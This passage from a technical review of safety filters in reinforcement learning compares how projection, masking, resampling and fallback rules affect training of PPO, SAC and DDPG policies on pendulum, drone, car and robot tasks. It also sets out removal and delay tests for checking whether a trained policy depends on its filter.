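The rule also changes where the agent gathers its data. Suppose the vehicle in the running example starts 0.2 from the wall and keeps drawing a₁ from the same distribution, centred on 0.8. Under projection, it almost always reaches the wall in one step and then stays there in 99.6% of steps. Its distance from the wall averages about 0.10 under resampling and about 0.14 under rescaling with clipped proposals. With the stopping fallback, it stays where it is in 98% of steps. An agent trained with projection therefore collects nearly all its data at the edge of the safe region, which fits Krasowski and colleagues' observation that projection often leaves few safe actions to choose from.

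All these rules keep the episode going, which can matter more than the differences between them. Suppose an unfiltered policy has a 5% chance of crashing at each step, and a crash ends the episode. Episodes then last 20 steps on average, and fewer than one in 28,000 reaches step 200. If the task's main reward comes late, the learner may never receive it. With a reliable filter, every episode can run to the end.

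The drawback is that a learner behind a perfect filter gets no data about failure, so its critic can only extrapolate beyond the boundary, and its value estimates there may be too high. Cai and colleagues nevertheless present it as an advantage that their learner has no direct exposure to unsafe actions or their consequences. Unfiltered SAC gets the missing information by failing. In the Safety Gymnasium experiments described earlier, its violations became rarer as training went on, because each one ended the episode and the agent lost all later reward.

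### PPO and SAC under projection and the ray mask

Walter and colleagues trained PPO, SAC and SHAC on their three tasks. For PPO and SAC, they applied the filter after the policy and did not pass information about the correction to the learner. The table gives average returns over ten seeds, leaving out runs that did not converge.

| Task | Algorithm | No filter | Projection | Linear ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
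| Pendulum | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| Quadrotor | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| Energy management | PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |
| | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |

PPO improved greatly on both balancing tasks. Walter and colleagues explain that safety and reward are closely linked in these tasks, so the filter guides exploration towards useful states. The size of the pendulum gain should be read with caution, because the 95% confidence interval for unfiltered PPO runs from −1,174 to 300 even though the return on this task cannot be positive. This suggests that a few failed runs greatly lowered the average, and that the filter mainly prevented those failures.

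SAC did the opposite on the pendulum. With a filter, it was close to optimal at the first evaluation and then got worse, while the critic's error kept growing. Walter and colleagues attribute this to SAC's reliance on the probability of the chosen action, which no longer describes what the system executes. Action aliasing cannot be the whole cause, because the ray mask has none and SAC failed with it too. Filtered SAC's published count of 2,504 steps, the lowest on this task, probably marks the first evaluation rather than fast learning, since a run that starts well and ends badly reaches its final level immediately.

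On the quadrotor, filtered SAC made little progress until new data had replaced the contents of its memory about twice, and then improved suddenly. Walter and colleagues suspect that the early data contained little information, but they could not explain the jump.

On the energy task, PPO's return was about 150 times worse under the ray mask than under projection, whereas SAC did far better under the mask. Walter and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to slower learning along the ray. Less effective exploration may explain the slower learning. PPO estimates its gradient from the differences in return that its own noise causes, and the mask shrinks those differences while the environment's randomness stays the same. If a mask reduces their spread to 60% of its original value, PPO needs about 2.8 times as many samples for the same accuracy, and even more when the safe set is narrower. SAC can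 average over a large memory of past data, which may be why the mask did not hurt it in the same way.

The comparison between the rules is also uneven. Three of the ten PPO runs under projection did not converge, so the average leaves them out. All ten runs under the mask count as converged, even though they settled on very poor policies. Walter and colleagues tuned the algorithms only for training without a filter, so the improvements are more convincing than the failures, some of which might disappear with better settings.

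### Filtering, penalties and safe starts on a drone

Filtering is often only one of several changes to the training process. *Safety Filtering While Training* tested three changes separately and together, using PPO and a predictive filter:

- The filter corrects unsafe actions during training, and the learner stores its proposals.
- The reward includes a penalty for the squared size of each correction.
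- Episodes start only in states from which the filter can find a safe plan. If a random starting state has none, the simulator draws another.

The simulated drone had to fly a figure eight, but the permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking was unsafe. PPO without a filter broke a limit in 83% of its training steps. Unfiltered training did not converge when episodes ended at the first violation, so the researchers let episodes continue. For the experiments on a real drone, they trained the policies in a more detailed simulator and flew each one five times. The table compares training without a filter, training without a filter but with a penalty for violations, and training with all three changes. The filter was active in every evaluation.

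| Drone | Training | Return | Unsafe training steps | Rate of change of commands | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | No filter | 200 | 83% | 16.4 | 2.3 ms |
| | No filter, violation penalty | 210 | 67% | 4.7 | 2.8 ms |
| | All three changes | 214 | 0.2% | 7.5 | 11.6 ms |
| Real | No filter | 264 | 48% | 237 | 14.4 ms |
| | No filter, violation penalty | 312 | 14% | 144 | 14.2 ms |
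| | All three changes | 316 | 6% | 200 | 16.4 ms |

The three changes clearly improved safety during training, though some violations remained because the filter's constraints were soft. Their effect on the final return was less impressive. In simulation, where the highest possible return was 250, the differences were smaller than the standard deviations of 14 to 17. On the real drone, where the highest possible return was 375, the full method beat plain PPO by 20%, but an ordinary violation penalty did almost as well.

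The larger benefit was speed. With filtering and safe starts, PPO reached 80% of its final return in a tenth of the steps that standard training needed, and it passed a return of 200 in 40% of the steps. But each step took about five times as long in the basic simulator, so filtered training would have needed about half the computing time to reach the 80% level and about twice the computing time to reach a return of 200. In the detailed simulator, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step, so any saving in steps would reduce computing time almost proportionally.

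Of the three changes, filtering nearly eliminated violations, the correction penalty produced smoother commands and a higher return, and safe starts significantly improved both learning speed and final return. Some of the faster learning usually credited to a filter may therefore come from better starting states, which a designer can use without correcting any actions.

Among the versions with all three changes, the agent learned fastest with a penalty weight of 10 and reached the best final return with a weight of 1. With a weight of 100, the return fell to 202, although the commands were the smoothest of all.

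### A drifting car

A car in a controlled drift is another system where small mistakes quickly end an episode. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter*, trained a DDPG policy to choose a path's curvature and estimate the road's friction ten times a second. A separate controller handled the steering and the driving force. The filter corrected only the curvature, to keep the car within 1.5 m of the path. An episode ended early if the car strayed more than 5 m.

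The filter's corrections shrank as training went on. Average rewards rose faster and reached a higher level than without the filter, and episodes grew longer. In the final test, the average sideways error was 26% lower and the average heading error 42% lower than without the filter. Training with the filter took 19 hours 15 minutes instead of 16 hours 43 minutes, about 15% longer for the same maximum number of episodes.

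The filter stayed on during the final test, so its corrections there, rather than better learning, may explain part of the improvement. The faster rise in rewards is ambiguous too, because a filter improves the behaviour of even an untrained policy. The shrinking corrections are better evidence that the policy itself learned to drive more safely.

### When filtering speeds up learning and when it narrows it

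A filter saves the most time when the reward draws the agent towards danger, as on the Circle task in Safety Gymnasium. It saved less time on the Goal task, where the shortest route often avoided the obstacles anyway.

A safe set that contains information about the task also helps. In balancing, it keeps the system close to where the controller should hold it. A safe set that only excludes a few distant hazards gives no such guidance. Walter and colleagues conclude that using a filter just for efficiency makes sense only if the safe set is informative or the simulation requires a lot of computation. The efficiency gain depends on how good the set is, while the computation the filter needs depends only on the set's shape and number of dimensions. The case for a filter is stronger on physical machines, where every failed attempt takes time and may damage hardware.

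Filtering narrows learning when the executed actions vary too little, or when a cautious filter blocks states that the best policy would use. More training does not solve the second problem, because the agent can never visit the blocked states. The first problem is easy to miss because the proposed actions and their entropy can look normal, but designers can detect it by logging the spread of the executed actions alongside that of the proposals. If the executed spread is close to zero in states where the filter often intervenes, an intervention penalty can bring the proposals back towards the safe set. Under a remapping, the designer can increase the policy's noise to make up for the shrinkage, as long as clipping does not push the more widely spread samples back onto the boundary.

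## Testing whether the policy has come to rely on the filter

A policy can earn a high return even if most of the actions it proposes are unsafe, because the filter corrects them before they reach the machine. Training curves can't show whether the policy relies on the filter in this way, because the filter is on throughout training. The direct test is to switch the filter off after training and evaluate the same policy again.

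### How reliance arises

The vehicle in the earlier example starts 0.5 from a wall, with a barrier gain of 2 and a time step of 0.1. One policy always proposes speed 1. Another proposes twice the distance to the wall, which is the highest speed the filter allows. With the filter on, both policies produce the same speeds, positions and rewards. When the filter is removed, the first policy drives the vehicle into the wall in five steps, while the second behaves as before.

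Unsafe proposals carry no penalty, so training does not favor safe ones, but neither policy exploits the filter. The constant policy may even be easier to learn, because its output does not depend on the distance.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, add two causes. The critic can overvalue unsafe proposals, and the training data lack the near-collision states that the policy will reach without the filter. In their hardest test, three simulated robots had to cross a circle with four obstacles in the middle. After training with SAC and a projection filter, the policy had not learned to avoid collisions. When it ran without the filter, every robot reached its goal, but the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes.

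A version that learned only from executed actions collided in 8.0% of episodes. This supports the first explanation, although the two learning algorithms also differ in other ways. When Gadipudi and colleagues put 16 robots in the arena, both versions collided in every episode. This fits the second explanation, because the data contained no crowds.

### CBF-RL with and without its filter

*CBF-RL* gives the clearest comparison of training with a filter, with a penalty, with both and with neither. The task was to steer a point-like robot past obstacles to a goal. The start, goal and obstacles were placed at random. The filter was a closed-form barrier filter that projected unsafe velocities onto the boundary. The penalty had one part that grew with the violation of the barrier condition and another that grew with the size of the correction, up to a fixed maximum. The researchers trained each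 version with PPO in 4,096 parallel simulations and tested it in 1,000 random environments. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The filter-only policy relied heavily on its filter, since its success rate without it was only 38.7%. That was almost 13 points below the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty, and with 1,000 environments the gap is too large to be chance in the choice of environments. But filter-only training did not necessarily produce a bad controller, because the policy did as well as any other with the filter on. The 38.7% also can't be taken as a general measure of reliance, because the paper reports one success rate per version, with no spread between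 training runs, and another random seed might have given quite a different figure.

The 51.4% is a weak baseline because the reward gave that policy little incentive to avoid obstacles, except that a crash ended its progress. The policy lost only one point directly for a collision and earned 20 for a full-speed step towards the goal. The safety penalty was far larger, and its second part alone subtracted about 63 points for a correction of 0.5 in speed.

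The penalty accounts for nearly all of the policy's success when it runs without a filter. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate only from 91.9% to 92.7%, which is within sampling error. The filter made training safe, and learning was faster with it. It may also have helped the policy handle disturbances. When the researchers added random velocity errors with a standard deviation of 20% of the top speed, the policy trained with both the penalty and the filter reached the goal in 91.7% of environments when run without a filter, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

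Even the policy trained with both failed in 73 of the 1,000 environments without its filter, and in only 10 with it.

The researchers then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation with both the filter and the penalty. They ran it without the filter because noisy position estimates and limited on-board computing make a runtime filter hard to use on such a robot. The robot slowed down or turned away from obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs with 0.3 m risers by sensing its own joints and balance, without any camera view of the stairs. A policy trained without the filter and penalty caught its feet on these stairs and stumbled. These trials show that the approach can work on real hardware, but the researchers reported no success counts, and the trials can't separate the filter's contribution from the penalty's.

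Gadipudi and colleagues tested the same combination of filter and penalty on teams of robots, using SAC instead of PPO. With one robot, it worked almost as well as their own method. With two obstacles and three robots that had inertia, the robots collided in about 23% of episodes after the filter was removed. With four obstacles, collisions rose to between 44% and 67%, and only about one robot in eight reached its goal. Hardly any reached their goals even with the filter on, so the penalty itself had damaged the policy. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that every route through a crowded crossing comes close to something, and the penalty discouraged them all.

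### A heavier penalty on a drone

*Safety Filtering While Training* includes a removal test at several penalty weights for the simulated drone that had to fly a figure eight slightly larger than the permitted area. The highest possible return is 250.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
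| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policy with the best filtered return was almost useless without the filter. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 removed this dependence and lowered the filtered return by only about 3 points, far less than the standard deviation of 14. At weight 10, however, the return without the filter varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50.

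A removal test has to count constraint violations as well as measure the return, because a policy with a stable return can still be unsafe. When the researchers removed the filter, all the policies broke the constraints, including those at penalty weights 10 and 100, though heavier penalties led to fewer violations.

### Reliance varies from run to run

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the largest removal study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents with PPO and SAC, using ten random seeds per setting, and evaluated every final policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions under a speed limit that tightens near the target. The table shows PPO's success rates with a fallback filter that simulates its backup controller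 to decide whether a proposal is safe.

| Task | Intervention penalty | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | no | 92% | 34% |
| | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | no | 50% | 44% |
| | yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes learn to depend on the filter. In the settings that showed reliance, only some seeds produced it. The pendulum policies no longer triggered the filter by the end of training, so removing it changed nothing. The penalty made reliance less likely but did not rule it out, perhaps because the penalty was a small constant, whatever the size of the correction.

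An agent can rely on the filter even if its success rate barely changes without it. With another fallback filter, which checked a precomputed safe set, unpenalized PPO agents docked in two dimensions 85% of the time with the filter and 83% without. But the filter had intervened on about 69% of steps, and without it the agents broke the speed limits 155 times per episode. With a penalty, the success rate was similar and violations fell to about one per episode.

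Which action the algorithm stored also affected how much the policy relied on the filter. When PPO made the error described earlier and stored the executed action together with its log-probability, the pendulum still stayed up for all 200 steps with the filter on, but episodes lasted only 65 steps on average without it. SAC can learn from actions its policy did not choose, and when it stored executed actions, it performed equally well with and without the filter.

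Hamilton and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty for violations but no filter. These agents were among the best performers and did not become dependent on a filter. So when unsafe training is acceptable, as in simulation, the simplest way to avoid reliance is to train without the filter.

Another option is to withdraw the filter gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) applied a shield with a probability that fell from 1 to 0 during training. The agents kept performing about as well as permanently shielded ones. They still broke the safety rule, but much less often than agents that never had a shield.

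### What each correction rule leaves behind

The correction rules differ in what the policy learns about its own unsafe proposals, and therefore in what it retains once the filter is removed. No study has compared all the rules in one removal test. The table separates measured results from inferences based on the rule's formula or the running example.

| Correction rule | Proposals after removal | Basis |
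|---|---|---|
| Euclidean projection | undetermined along the outward normal | derived; large drops measured |
| Optimization-based filter | the same, with a boundary that moves | derived; large drops measured |
| Invertible remapping | meaningless without the map | derived only |
| Masking | preferences among masked actions are untrained | derived; drops measured |
| Resampling | the best centre may be unsafe | derived only |
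| Fallback controller | may depend on the fallback as part of the plan | reliance measured; strategy partly inferred |

Under projection, the stalled policy in the running example proposes (0.8, 0.5) and earns −0.04. Without the filter, the same proposal breaks the limit and earns −0.64. A squared penalty brings the first coordinate to about 0.207, just over the limit of 0.2, so the policy would still fail a strict removal test at every step. A designer who expects to remove the filter could train with a slightly tighter limit, so that proposals just over it still stay within the real one.

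Removing the map from a remapped policy changes the meaning of every output. Coordinate rescaling turns the trained output of 2/3 into the best action, 0, but 2/3 is unsafe if sent directly to the machine. The map is part of the controller, just like the last layer of the network, so this does not mean that the policy learned badly. A more informative test keeps the map and introduces errors into the safe set it depends on.

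Under resampling with a fixed standard deviation of 0.3, the best centre in the running example was about 0.74. Without the filter, 96% of draws from that policy would be unsafe. Nobody seems to have measured how often training produces such a policy.

If the fallback performs well, a policy can earn more reward by relying on it. In the earlier example, stopping earned more reward than the untrained policy's own safe actions, so the gradient favoured proposals that triggered the fallback. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a related effect in controllers that choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. With a shield, they needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode than without it. The paper attributes this to the shield's hard safety floor, which the policy can use to wait longer. It does not measure how much of the reduction comes from the policy learning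 to rely on the shield.

Hamilton and colleagues trained agents using PPO and an intervention penalty to compare fallback filters with barrier filters that make the smallest correction. The fallback filter with a precomputed safe set gave the most consistent results after the filter was removed. They suggest this is because it intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent gathers more varied data of its own. The fallback filter that simulated its backup controller did much worse in two dimensions, so how a filter decides when to intervene can matter as much as the correction it makes.

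### Whether reliance matters if the filter stays

One view is that reliance on the filter is harmless as long as the same filter stays in place. *Safety Filtering While Training* adopts this view explicitly, and *FAITH* takes the same approach by leaving safety out of the task reward. The 2025 theorem supports this view by showing that a perfect filter does not lower the best achievable return.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to competition. It proves that if two players with perfect filters reach an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its policy, their filtered behaviour is also an equilibrium among all safe policies. An opponent that stays safe therefore cannot exploit this behaviour.

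Their experiments used two simulated four-legged robots. In the first game, each robot tried to cross the other's line, and it lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In the second game, one robot attacked and the other defended. The researchers trained the filter first and then trained the task policies with the filter on. They also trained other policies without a filter and tested those both alone and with the same filter added afterwards. The table shows two of the four alternatives.

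| Training | Filter in the test | Wins, equal roles | Safe games, equal roles | Wins, attack and defence | Safe games, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With filter | on | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Violations end the episode | off | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| | on | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Violations cost a penalty | off | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| | on | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |

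Adding the filter after training usually made the robots safer, but it did little to raise their win rate in the first game and lowered it in the second. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions because they had never learned to work with the filter. On a real robot playing against a human, the filter-trained policy scored in seven of ten attacks and defended successfully in seven of ten defences. The best alternative succeeded in five attacks and six defences, but with only ten trials of each, the difference is too small to show which policy is better.

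These results are good evidence for training with the filter that will be used at deployment, but weaker evidence that relying on it is harmless. Even with the filter, about one game in ten included a violation. The tournament also didn't test the filter-trained policy without its filter, so the policy's reliance remains unmeasured. Nor did it test combining the filter with an intervention penalty. Studies that compared filtering with and without the penalty got mixed results. In *CBF-RL*, with the filter on, the penalty hardly changed the success rate (98.8% without it, 99.0% with it). In the docking experiments with the simulating fallback filter, the penalty lowered success from 92% to 73% in two dimensions but raised it from 50% to 89% in three.

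The opposing view is that the policy's proposals should be safe without correction. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) takes this approach for policies that copy an expert. The method uses a filter only during training. It alternates one step that moves the policy towards the expert's actions with a block of safety steps that move its proposals towards their nearest safe actions.

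Alternating reward steps with safety steps avoids a weakness of adding a penalty to the loss. If the running example has no filter and the best value of the first coordinate is 0.6, a squared penalty of weight 10 makes the policy settle at about 0.24, where the reward and penalty gradients balance. Any finite weight leaves the policy outside the limit of 0.2. If training instead alternates one reward step of size 0.1 with safety steps that each remove a fifth of the excess over 0.2, the policy settles at about 0.38 with one safety step per reward step and about 0.22 with eight. More safety steps bring it as close to 0.2 as the designer wants.

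Cao and Borrelli tested this in simulated car racing, with no filter at evaluation.

| Training | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Copy the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Penalty in the loss, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
| Penalty in the loss, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating steps, weight 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Copying a filtered expert was not enough, so training on corrected actions alone may not remove a policy's reliance on the filter. The copy makes small errors, which lead it to states that the safe demonstrations never covered.

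The theory does not explain the racing result, as Cao and Borrelli acknowledge. The filter corrected only 6% to 7.5% of the states used for the safety steps, too few for the theorem's conditions to hold. The improvement came mainly from the training data, because the safer policy visited different states, where the expert's actions were safer to copy. The experiment used imitation learning, so it is unclear whether alternating steps would work as well with a reward. Cao and Borrelli still call a runtime filter "a sensible fallback", because their guarantees cover only the training states.

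Both sides would keep a filter where a guarantee is essential, but they disagree about whether to spend effort making the policy safe without it. A policy that is safe on its own provides a backup if the filter's model is wrong, its sensors fail or its computation arrives late. It is also necessary if the filter is too slow to deploy. In the tests by Gadipudi and colleagues, the joint filter for 20 robots took 16.9 ms, a third of each control period, while a robot's own policy took 0.6 ms. Reliance is easier to accept when the filter is simple and well tested, or when the policy benefits from relying on it, as with the longer waiting times above.

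Gadipudi and colleagues show that a policy can also learn from a filter how to operate without it. During training, their method generates artificial states in which robots are about to collide, computes the filter's action for each, and trains the policy to imitate it. With robots that sensed only their surroundings, the resulting policies had no collisions in 1,800 unfiltered test episodes with up to three robots. The true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.17% per episode, at 95% confidence.

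### A test procedure

The first test is to log, with the filter on, how often it intervenes and how large its corrections are. These two measures can differ because a policy that stops just outside the boundary needs constant but tiny corrections, while one that is usually safe may need a few very large ones. In the docking experiments with the precomputed safe set, the intervention penalty cut the average correction from 0.94 to 0.06.

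A high intervention rate does not prove that the policy is dangerous. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), about two thirds of a drone policy's proposed actions broke the layer's constraint. But that constraint was conservative, so a correction did not necessarily mean that a collision was close. Only testing the policy with the layer removed can show whether it is dangerous on its own.

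The removal test compares the policy's performance in simulation with the filter on and off, from the same starting states. It should use the version of the policy that will be deployed, with exploration noise switched off if it will be off in deployment, and should be repeated for several training seeds. Violations, task success and return should be recorded separately, and an episode should end at any violation from which the real machine could not recover. A policy trained without the filter should be tested in the same two ways, because otherwise a low score might only mean that the task is hard. This comparison also shows how much performance would be lost by adding the filter only after training.

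While the filter's corrections are off, it can still run in the background and record how far each proposal exceeds its constraint. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that these excesses do not build up indefinitely for simple robots whose action is their velocity. If the barrier gain is α and the excess never goes above ν, a robot that starts inside the filter's limit never gets more than ν/α beyond it. For the vehicle with a gain of 2, a policy that never exceeds the permitted speed by more than 0.1 overshoots the limit by at most 0.05. The vehicle does not hit the wall if the limit was set at least that far from it.

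A filter that will stay in place can still fail, so the last test alters it. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, lowered the road friction in a racing simulator without adjusting the filter to match. At the original friction, the policy did not crash in 60 laps with either a permissive or a cautious filter setting. At the lower friction, it crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the permissive setting and in none with the cautious one. Without a filter, it crashed in all 60. The policy had not trained with a filter, so a policy can need one without having learned to rely on it.

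A delay is just as easy to test. The table gives results for the two policies from the start of this section when the filter uses an old measurement of the distance.

| Filter | Always proposes speed 1 | Proposes twice the distance |
|---|---|---|
| On | safe, corrected from the second step | safe, never corrected |
| One step late | safe | safe |
| Two steps late | hits the wall on step 7 | safe |
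| Off | hits the wall on step 5 | safe |

The two policies earn the same return with the normal filter, but one of them crashes when the filter's measurements are delayed by 0.2.
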